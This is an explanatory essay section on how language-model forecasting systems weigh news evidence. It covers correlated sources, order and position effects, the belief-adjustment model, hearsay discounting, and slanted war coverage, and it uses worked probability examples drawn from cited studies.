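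The same reasoning applies when a system combines forecasts from several models. Halawi's system averages six forecasts that rely on the same retrieved articles. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the six would be equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent forecasts. Averaging them would reduce random variation but do little to correct a mistake in the articles.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that, more than half of the time, a group of agents that read one shared feed accepted a rumour the feed suggested but didn't establish. It did so whether the agents voted or a separate judge reviewed their conclusions, even though the judge could read the original material. Using different models may not solve the problem, since Shao and colleagues cite evidence that large, accurate models from different companies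 tend to make the same errors. A person makes the same mistake if they take an AI adviser's agreement as confirmation when both have read the same articles.

### Why repeats can seem both too strong and too weak

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that pieces of evidence presented in sequence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, whereas some other studies find that models respond too strongly as evidence accumulates. The finding comes from more than ten million trials with 12 models. In a typical trial, a model that has begun to form an answer to an arithmetic problem is told that a calculator gives a different one.

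Their explanation is that new evidence makes a model discount what it already believed. For two possible answers, their rule can be written as:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + effect of the new evidence

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. In the arithmetic trials, it was between 0.20 and 0.65.

This could reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose w is 0.4, the forecast starts at 50%, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds. The first report raises the forecast to 75%. If the same weight applies to the earlier log-odds, a second report brings them to 0.4 × 1.1 + 1.1 = 1.54, or 82%. Two independent reports should have given 90%, so the model appears to discount repetition. But if the second report was a copy, the forecast should have stayed at 75%, so the model has also counted the copy as new evidence. Both patterns can arise even if the model does not distinguish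 copies from independent reports.

The tasks differ in other important ways. A model can often work out an arithmetic answer, but it can't check a claim about an invented person, so reports should have more influence on such claims. Kawada and Kellis also studied evidence that arrives after the model has formed a view, while Metales and colleagues put all the copies in one request. And a true-or-false answer can exaggerate a small change. If a model is 45% confident in most claims after one report and 55% confident after a copy, its acceptance rate could jump from near zero to near 100%.

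A cleaner test would compare how far a forecast moves after a copy with how far it moves after an independent report, from the same starting point. The copy should have no effect. In the example above both would have the same effect, which would show that the model was only forgetting its earlier evidence. Shao and colleagues ran a version of this test by replacing one report with a copy, a paraphrase or a new report from the same source. Opus and Sol moved by the correct amount for the new report and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. Haiku moved 1.2 to 2.8 times as far as it should have on new reports. The input identified the source of each report, which search results seldom do clearly.

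## The order in which evidence is read

Kawada and Kellis propose a rule in which a model discounts its earlier evidence whenever it receives new evidence. A forecaster that followed this rule would make different forecasts if it read the same articles in a different order. Psychologists call the effect primacy if earlier information has more influence and recency if later information does. Both occur in people and in language models, and a single model can switch from one to the other when it reasons before answering.

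### Position, date and search rank

Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that the dockworkers' talks have broken down and on Wednesday that they have resumed. A forecaster who reads both dated reports should reach the same forecast whichever comes first in the text, because Bayes' rule adds up log-odds and the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call this property path independence in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

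The weight of a single report can still depend on its position. A forecaster who reads the newspaper's original story and its word-for-word reprint should give a likelihood ratio of 3 to whichever comes first and no weight to the other. The combined ratio is 3 in either order, so an experimenter looking for order effects should compare the final forecasts, not the updates after each report.

The dates of the events, unlike the order in which the evidence is read, should affect the forecast. If the talks had resumed on Monday and broken down on Wednesday, a strike would be more likely, so the forecast should be higher.

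Search rank can also be informative. Halawi's system lists its 15 article summaries with the most relevant first, so an article's position is evidence of how relevant it is to the question, though not of which answer it supports. A model given this information could reasonably give more attention to the top of the list. To measure the effect of position alone, experimenters have to order the articles randomly and, ideally, tell the model that the order is random.

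### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of order effects in people is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in its full form in 1992. A person starts from a current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the basic equation, which amounts to:

new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

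Here s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 to +1, and R is the reference point that the person compares it with. For someone judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, R is 0. The weight w depends on the old belief:

- for supporting evidence, w = β × (1 − old belief);
- for opposing evidence, w = α × old belief.

The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. The stronger a belief is, the more negative evidence lowers it and the less positive evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

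Suppose a person with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) starts with a belief of 0.5. Evidence of +0.4 raises the belief by 0.5 × 0.4, to 0.70. Evidence of −0.4 then lowers it by 0.70 × 0.4, to 0.42. In the reverse order, the belief first falls to 0.30 and then rises by 0.70 × 0.4, to 0.58. The later evidence has the larger effect both times. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong and opposite items would cancel and leave the belief at 0.5.

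The gap between the two orders is 0.16, the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4). With full sensitivity, this holds for any starting belief. Two supporting items give the same result in either order, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Two opposing items also give the same result in either order, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 0.

The model therefore predicts recency when people revise their belief after each item and the items conflict. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied this to auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence, and more of it when the items were further apart, as the product rule implies. Training people to understand the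 task did not remove the recency effect.

The model predicts that people who read everything before making a single judgment will behave differently. If the series is short and simple, they should anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for the rest, which produces primacy. If the items are complex, they should revert to revising after each item, which produces recency. In a long series, they should become less sensitive to new evidence as they read, which again favours the early items.

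Solomon Asch's 1946 result, described in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), fits the prediction for short, simple series. His participants judged a person from a list of words that ran from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse, and the early words shaped their impressions more. Primacy can also come from uncertainty about which prior to start with. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), a person begins with several possible priors and uses the first evidence to select among them, and that selection carries over when they read later evidence.

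### Contrast or forgetting

A simpler possible explanation for recency effects is that people give too little weight to what they believed before. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* reports an experiment in which people saw a series of coloured beads and estimated how likely it was that the beads came from a particular hidden box. After eight beads, the estimates were higher when the beads supporting that box were concentrated near the end than when the sequence was reversed. In a human version of Kawada and Kellis's rule, this pattern was stronger in participants who gave less weight to their prior beliefs.

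The two explanations make different predictions when all the evidence points the same way. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reads two independent reports, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 9. The belief-adjustment model predicts the same final belief in either order. If the forecaster instead keeps only 0.4 of its earlier log-odds when it reads a new report, it reaches 93% if the stronger report comes last and 88% if it comes first. The correct answer is 96%. An experimenter could use such pairs to test which explanation, if either, fits a particular language model.

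### One finding in four places

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models short summaries of published biology experiments and asked for the probability of a related hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. To measure the effect of position, they placed one strong supporting finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten summaries. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order.

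The first-place bias is the log-odds of the forecast when the finding comes first, minus the average log-odds when it comes later. It is in decibans, a unit in which +1 multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column converts the bias into percentage points for a forecast that would otherwise be 50%.

| Model | First-place bias (decibans) | Change from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +5.8 |
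| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | +0.69 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | +0.20 | +1.2 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −1.6 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −1.6 |

Ibis0 is the Qwen model further trained on forecasts of this kind. The classifier version returns a number without writing any text. Every bias except GPT-5.6-sol's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

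These effects are small. Even the largest is about the size of the difference Lu and Zhang saw between two identical runs of their small forecaster. Igoe and colleagues could detect it only because they averaged over 768 cases.

An accurate model could still show position effects. The classifier had the best Brier score in the study but also the largest first-place bias. GPT-5.6-sol had no measurable bias, but its Brier score was not significantly better than always answering 50%.

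Neutral summaries have a strength of 0 in the belief-adjustment model, so it predicts no order effect in this test. The primacy effect in the Qwen models must therefore have another cause. The test also leaves out conflicting evidence, for which the belief-adjustment model predicts the largest order effects. News about a dispute often conflicts, so the small biases in the table may understate how much order would affect a forecaster.

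### When two sources conflict

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used conflicting evidence. Each problem concerns a risk between 0 and 1, such as the risk that a patient's condition will get worse. The model must predict whether the risk will be above or below 0.5 at a later time. It sees a list of readings taken one minute apart and a written summary, and the two point to opposite answers.

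In the basic version, both sources covered the same period and nothing showed which was right. Nearly all of the seven models were more accurate when the correct source came last, although position should have made no difference. The numbers were influential in either position, but the written summary was much more influential when it came last. The Qwen3 models gave the numbers so much weight that the larger models sometimes did worse than chance when the summary was right.

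A second version separated the position of the evidence from its date. The two sources covered different periods, both had timestamps, and the newer one was always right. The models followed the timestamps fairly well, and more consistently than they followed signs that a source was unreliable. Most still did better when the newer source came last, though Gemma-2-9B did well in either order.

Order mattered especially when Carletti and colleagues replaced one of the sources with a forecast from an outside tool. According to the instructions, the tool had analysed the same observations, so its forecast added little to the evidence the model already had. The forecast was also always wrong, though the model could not have detected this in advance. The Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero when the observations came first and the forecast last, and were substantially more accurate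 when the observations came last. Order affected Llama and Mistral much less.

All seven models are small (at most 14 billion parameters) and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that larger models that reason before answering would be steadier, but their study did not test this kind of conflict between sources.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

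Some forecasters update repeatedly as news comes in, which is closer to the step-by-step judgments in the belief-adjustment model. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compared language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that starts with a range of smooth curves and narrows it as it receives more points. Both received points from an unknown curve one at a time, ordered from most to least informative, from least to most informative, or at random.

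Given the same points in any order, the Gaussian process always ends in the same state, but the language models could end in different ones. Their confidence also fell partway through and then recovered, and the fall came earlier when the most informative points came first. The new points did not justify this fall, because each consistent point can only rule out possible curves. Inserting a point that contradicted the others made accuracy drop abruptly, and accuracy recovered least when that point came late.

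Lei and Cooper measured confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the words they wrote. A model's stated forecasts might be more or less steady than this measure. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a model playing a paediatrician reported different degrees of belief in a diagnosis depending on the order in which it consulted a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist, which suggests that order can affect stated beliefs too.

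### Reordering rows of data

A forecaster may also receive a table of past cases, such as twenty earlier port disputes and how each one ended. The order of the rows is irrelevant if the disputes are independent. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested whether changing the order affects a model's predictions. They generated artificial data in which an outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise, showed GPT-4o-mini some examples, and asked it to predict 1,000 new cases. They then repeated the test with the examples in reverse order.

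They also tried adding a sentence telling the model that the examples were in no particular order. The table gives the average error in one of their two data sets, where always guessing the average outcome would give an error of 1.59.

| Examples shown | Original order | Reversed | Reversed, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

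With ten examples, reversing the order increased the error by 69% and left the model's predictions only slightly better than guessing the average. The added sentence reduced that increase to 44%. With 20 examples, it reduced the increase from 32% to 15%, but with 500, the increase grew slightly, from 2% to 6%.

Liu and colleagues ran identical requests twice and found that reordering moved individual predictions significantly more than repeating the request did, so random variation does not explain the changes. When they reordered the data for a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, its average error changed by only 0.15%.

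However, Liu and colleagues compared reversed examples that included the added sentence with examples in the original order that did not, so their test mixes the effect of the sentence with the effect of the order. To separate the two, they would have needed to add the sentence to both orders. The sentence clearly did not restore the original accuracy, but how much order sensitivity remained is uncertain.

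Llama-3-8B, an open model, attended more to the first and last examples than to those in between when it wrote its prediction, which gives some indication of the cause. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues similarly found that language models used information less well when it was in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end, though the models they tested are now several generations old. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, cites an argument by Chowdhury that this U-shaped pattern is built into the architecture and exists before training. If so, later stages of development can apparently compensate for it, since GPT-5.6-sol gave almost the same forecast whether the strong finding came first or later.

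### Drift from earlier judgments

The order of questions can also matter. To save money, a company may have a model judge many items in one conversation, so the model reads each new item after its own earlier answers. Temkit tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged an item in a new conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges in which about 90% of the answers were the same, either "yes" or "no".

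The history changed the probability of an answer by an average of about five percentage points across 84,088 requests. The change was roughly twice as large for items on which the model's answers had varied without any history. Forecasting questions are usually uncertain, so the history may affect forecasts more than these averages suggest.

Temkit describes the change as a shift towards the earlier answers, but the paper's formula gives such a shift a positive score, and the reported average is negative. If both are correct as printed, the models moved away from their earlier answers, as a person might find a mediocre essay impressive after reading ten bad ones. The direction is less certain than Temkit's description implies. About 7% of the responses gave no clear yes or no, and under the least favourable assumption about those, the standardised effect shrinks from 0.17 to 0.025.

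If the models did shift towards their earlier answers, some of that shift could be sensible. A reviewer who has rejected nine of the last ten submissions has learned that most submissions are bad and should be more suspicious of a borderline one. But 50 earlier answers are much better evidence than five, and they had no more effect. Five skewed answers also had the same effect wherever they appeared in a conversation of 50.

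People also carry impressions from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this carryover is reasonable because the AI was the same across tasks.

Temkit's remedy is to start a new conversation for each item. A forecasting system can do this easily, and it also keeps the forecast on one question from anchoring the next.

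### No common direction

According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, order effects in people are largely established, but their direction is much less clear. The same is true of language models. Carletti and colleagues found that later evidence usually had more influence, while four of the seven set-ups in Igoe and colleagues' test favoured the first position, and Zhang and colleagues' text-order scores showed strong effects in both directions.

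The direction of the bias can change within one model. When Qwen3 and Ibis0 reasoned before answering, the bias of each moved towards later evidence by a little under half a deciban. This reduced Qwen3's preference for evidence in the first position, but turned Ibis0's slight preference for the first position into a slight preference for later ones. A correction that a developer worked out for a model answering without reasoning could therefore make its forecasts worse when it reasons, and vice versa.

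### Shuffling the articles

Asking for several forecasts, shuffling the articles each time and averaging the results reduces order effects in either direction. An average over every possible order cannot depend on the order. With fewer random orders, some of the effect remains, and its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. If order alone gave a system's forecasts a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, averaging six random orders would reduce this to about 2.4 points and improve the expected Brier score by 0.003. Halawi's system already makes six forecasts for each question, so it could show the articles in a different order each time without making any more forecasts.

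With 15 articles, moving each one along by one place for every new forecast, and the last one to the front, would put every article in every position after 15 forecasts. Reversing the list would be a poor substitute because the eighth article would stay eighth, so a model that neglects the middle of its input would neglect that article both times.

Averaging the answers from both orders removes only the part of the error that changes with the order. In the example with likelihood ratios of 3 and 9, the forgetful forecaster's two answers average 91%, but the correct answer is 96%. Igoe and colleagues found a similar problem when they paired a supporting finding with its mirror image. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the answers, and compared the result with the sum of the two findings' separate effects. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the average still differed from that sum by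 7.54 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds. The difference was 1.55 decibans for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6-sol.

Shuffling also discards any information in the original order, so a system should print each article's date and, if it is useful, its search rating. For a model known to favour later text, an alternative is to sort the articles by date with the newest last. Most of the models Carletti and colleagues tested did best with this order, but the latest article may then get more weight than its content deserves.

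None of these experiments shuffled the news articles given to a forecaster. An experimenter could do this by saving the articles for a set of open questions and collecting forecasts with the articles in several random orders. Repeated forecasts from a single order would measure how much forecasts vary by chance, and any additional variation between orders would be the effect of position. Once the questions resolved, the experimenter could compare Brier scores to test whether averaging over orders improved accuracy more than averaging the same number of forecasts from one fixed order.

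## Genuine news that points the wrong way

Shuffling the articles evens out the effect of their order, but some articles mislead wherever they appear. An accurate, vivid report can still be a poor guide to what will happen next. People tend to overreact to evidence like this, and language models have some of the same weaknesses.

### Strength and reliability

A very warm letter of recommendation may come from somebody who hardly knows the candidate. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky call the letter's warmth the strength of the evidence and the writer's credibility its weight. They argue that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight. Their "weight" is a property of the evidence, whereas a cue weight describes the judge, so "reliability" is a clearer word for what they mean.

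Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, included an early version of the paper. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one particular side three times out of five. They didn't know which side, and had to estimate the probability that it was heads after reading the results of some spins. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds = (h − t) × ln 1.5 = n × (h − t)/n × ln 1.5

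where h is the number of heads, t the number of tails and n the total. The sample size n measures reliability and (h − t)/n measures strength. Doubling either one should have the same effect.

Heads lead tails by five both in five heads from five spins and in 19 heads from 33 spins, so both results justify a probability of 88%. The median student answered 92.5% for the first and 60% for the second. Over all 12 samples, the strength of the evidence influenced the answers nearly six times as much as sample size did. This helped explain why earlier experiments had seemed to disagree, since people looked too bold when the evidence was striking but scarce and too cautious when there was plenty of evidence but it was less striking.

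A second experiment with 40 students added a base rate. When nine in ten coins of a type favoured heads and ten spins gave five heads and five tails, the right probability that the coin favoured heads was still 90%, but the median answer was 60%. When only one in ten favoured heads and ten spins gave eight heads, the right answer was 55%, but the median was 80%. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it in GPT-4 about as often as in people. More recent models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason, according to *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), but they then condemned a person who had also used them. A forecaster reading the news has a harder task, because it usually has to work out the base rate itself.

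### How much evidence a model thinks it has

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether nine open models keep track of the amount of evidence behind an estimate. They gave each model a set of coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. The number of new tosses that the old evidence was worth is

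w = m × a/S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is the influence the old proportion of heads still has on the estimate, and S is the influence of the new proportion. After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old proportion should have four times the influence of the new one, so w should be 16 × 4 = 64.

The models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the results were written out, and of between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the 8-billion-parameter models did. The smallest models gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64, much as the students neglected sample size. When the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, but a model that miscounted then relied on its wrong count.

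Many forecasting systems, including Halawi's, summarise articles before the forecasting model reads them. If the results for coin tosses carry over, summarising could make the same evidence count for much more or much less. The reliability of evidence can also affect one measure of a model's belief and not another. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), stronger evidence raised models' stated confidence, but GPT-4o's token probabilities did not properly reflect the source's credibility.

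### Where news helped and where it hurt

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered with and without up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

| Category (25 questions each) | Average of four models, no news | Average of four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
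|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

News helped most with finance and sports and hurt most with entertainment and technology. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not lose accuracy in any category, but it gained only five more correct answers out of 150.

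The Brier scores call for more caution. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model with 88% accuracy can't score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities always agree with its yes-or-no answers. The scoring may sometimes have treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

### A rumour, an acronym and a stock index

Karkar and Chopra illustrate three kinds of failure with one question each. They don't report how often each kind occurred.

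Their example of rumours receiving too much weight is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They didn't. Karkar and Chopra write that the model switched from a correct "no" to "yes" after reading headlines about a likely increase. The full record in their appendix shows that the model's probability rose only from 12% to 42%, so its answer was still "no". Some of that increase was reasonable, because the news included some reports that already put the tariffs at 145%, much closer to the threshold than the forecast without news had assumed.

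The second failure is definition drift, in which the articles change how the model interprets a term. In one example, the question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model interpreted MATS as an academic programme that usually opens applications around then, and gave a correct forecast of 58%. The search returned irrelevant articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model then treated the trucking show as the more likely meaning and lowered its forecast to 35%. Writing out the programme's full name in the question would probably have prevented the mistake.

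In the third example, the model relied on recent news and neglected everything else. On 11 June 2025 it had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, it didn't know the index's current level and answered 34%. The snippets reported that the index had returned to about 6,000 and that strategists had become more optimistic. The model raised its forecast to 54%, but the index stayed below 6,050.

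The model went wrong by using a bad base rate, not simply because the news was recent, since the current level was very useful information. The model's forecast relied on a rise of 0.8% over two days happening about half the time. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, which is fairly ordinary for a share index, a rise that large happens about 28% of the time. The news should therefore have lowered the forecast slightly.

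Old news can also mislead models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One search service sometimes returned articles several years old, which often confused the models even when they could see the publication date.

### Hearsay

A rumour deserves less weight than an established fact, so a model needs to tell them apart. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested this in 15 set-ups of various models. Each model read a short description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability of a related statement. It then read a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

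With the factual wording, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 5.4 points, about a fifth. The reduction was statistically clear in 13 of the 15 set-ups, where it ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. One of the two exceptions was gpt-oss-120b, where the reduction was only 0.9 points.

Nobody knows the correct reduction for these scenes, but the dock dispute gives a rough idea. If a breakdown in talks is as informative as the newspaper's report of one was (60% against 20%), knowing of it for certain raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. Now suppose the forecaster only hears of a breakdown from somebody who would report one 90% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.66/0.42, or about 1.6, and the forecast should rise only to 28%, about a third as far. If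 the speaker would report a breakdown only 5% of the time when there was none, the forecast should rise to 39%, about four fifths as far. GPT-6.1 Sol's discount would therefore suit a fairly trustworthy speaker, but probably not an anonymous rumour.

The strongest models also discounted hearsay less when it raised the probability of the statement than when it lowered it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay had 90% of the effect of a fact in the first case and 67% in the second. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 94% and 75%. A forecaster with this habit would treat a rumour that something will happen almost as a fact, but be more sceptical of a rumour that it won't. Jhang noticed the difference only after seeing the results, and OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite pattern.

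Hearsay also raised the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang interprets this as a change in direction rather than a simple discount. Random variation could explain some of the increase, because Jhang used separate requests to collect the estimates before and after the new sentence. If the real movement shrinks and the noise stays the same, more of the measured movements will have the wrong sign.

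### The Ukraine markets

A single misleading article may matter little if others point the other way, but reading more won't help if most of the coverage leans in one direction. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) looked for such a lean in English-language material about the war in Ukraine.

They used 111 markets from the prediction site Polymarket, covering January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were territorial, asking whether one side would control a particular place by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy. At about eight dates for each market, four models made forecasts for up to seven days ahead, which the researchers compared with the later market price. They collected about 93,000 predictions in all, with five versions of the context:

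- a description of the market and its current price;
- the same with a price chart;
- the description and price with English news articles;
- the full English context, which combined the chart and news with a war map and traders' comments;
- the full English context with Ukrainian military sources added, including General Staff reports, defence news sites and military bloggers.

The next table covers seven-day-ahead forecasts on the territorial markets, for the three models whose training data couldn't have included the outcomes. Bias is how many percentage points, on average, the forecasts of capture were above the later price. The last three columns compare the model's average error with the average error from predicting no change in the price, so a positive figure means the model did worse.

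| Model | Bias, price only | Bias, full English context | Bias, Ukrainian sources added | Error, price only (%) | Error, full English context (%) | Error, Ukrainian sources added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 | −5.3 | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 | +3.5 | +15.5 | +12.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +12.9 | +19.4 | +15.5 |
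| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +12.0 | +8.7 |

The English context raised the average bias from +2.0 to +3.4 points. The change was statistically clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The added context did not make forecasts worse on the diplomatic markets, which served as a placebo, so longer input alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

News articles account for only part of the added error. With English news alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 5.9% above the no-change baseline, compared with 15.5% with the full English context. The price chart alone slightly improved its forecasts, so much of the added error may have come from the war map, the traders' comments or the combination of everything.

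When the English context moved a forecast towards capture, it moved it in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. This happened just as often with a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though it had training data from after the markets closed. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the error comes mainly from the text rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on comparing the error rate with 50%. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, so prices must generally have fallen over time, and even random upward changes would probably have been wrong more than half the time. A better test would compare the models' upward changes with random ones of the same size. The same fall in prices could explain why ignoring every upward prediction made all three models in the table beat the no-change baseline.

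The market itself overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points compared with what happened. The models' bias of +3.4 is measured from the market price, so their forecasts may have been nearly 7 points too high compared with actual outcomes. There were too few captures to measure this error precisely.

Adding Ukrainian sources reduced the bias by only 0.1 to 0.3 points per model, and the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The added sources also made both Gemini 2.5 models about 6% less accurate on diplomatic questions. All the added bloggers and channels had a Ukrainian perspective. A source that leans the other way can reduce an average bias without being any more accurate, so the result doesn't show that the Ukrainian sources were better.

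The models' most cited analytical source was the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that publishes detailed reports on the fighting. Forecasts that cited it got the direction of the price right 51% of the time, compared with 62% for those that didn't. This fits Griffin and Tversky's account, because a detailed report of an attack is striking but is weak evidence of whether a city will fall by a given date. The models may also have cited the institute more often on harder questions.

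Bias accounts for only 2–9% of the models' squared error. Most of the error comes from forecasts that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If bias made up 5% of the squared error, a bias of 3.4 points would imply a typical error of about 15 points.

### Updates compared with a human crowd's

Models may also respond too little to genuine news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using a benchmark called EvolveCast. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and used forecasters' comments to work out when relevant news had appeared. Six small open models forecast each question as of the date it opened and again as of the date of the news. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

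The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22–35% of cases. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, did not consistently help and often made the larger models worse.

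Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models update far too little, but their figures don't establish this. As Jhang points out, the paper does not directly compare the size of the models' updates with the crowd's. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as movement. If the crowd went from 60% to 62%, a model that sensibly kept its answer at 6 would be marked wrong. The crowd may also have reacted to other events between the two dates that the models had no information about.

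A stronger model sometimes updated its forecasts when it should have left them unchanged. *FutureSim* (2026) replayed real events day by day to GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. When the model received no news after the first day, it still grew more confident, and its forecasts eventually became worse than the benchmark's reference forecast. It did much better with fresh news every day.

### Why searching still pays

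Despite these failures, forecasters usually do better with news. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) reports that research tools improved the accuracy and Brier score of all 12 models tested. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 34% correct to 48%. *Analyzing the Role of Context in Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Mutschlechner and Jatowt, 2025) also found a significant improvement from adding news articles to more than 600 questions.

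How much search helps depends on its quality. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared several methods on ForecastBench questions. Without search, the system had a Brier score of 0.123. Three fixed queries to the weaker of two search services improved this only to 0.122. The score was 0.114 when the model used the better service, chose its own queries and followed up on what it found. Weak search methods may partly explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search.

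Another part may be that those studies gave the models market prices, which already reflect much of the news. On 76 market questions, *AIA Forecaster* reports these Brier scores:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Search therefore helped even when the model had the price, and the combination beat the price by itself.

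Some of this gain may come from leaked outcomes. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. If leaks were independent, a forecaster that read 40 results would have a 49% chance of seeing at least one. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because El Lahib and colleagues' leak-free pages barely improved forecasts. It is unlikely to be zero, though, since a model can't otherwise know about anything that happened after its training.

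The models in the Ukraine study did worse when they had more to read, which seems to contradict these results. But they already had the market price, so a model that raised its forecast because of a reported advance may have counted the same news twice. The system in *AIA Forecaster* apparently either found information that the price didn't fully reflect or combined what it found with the price more sensibly.

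The slant in the coverage also does little harm compared with the usual benefit of search. A constant bias of 3.4 points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.034², or about 0.001, whereas search improved the score on the market questions by about 0.03. But the bias adds up when many forecasts share it. If each forecast were 3.4 points too high, an aid agency planning for refugees from 65 threatened towns would overestimate how many towns would be captured by about two.

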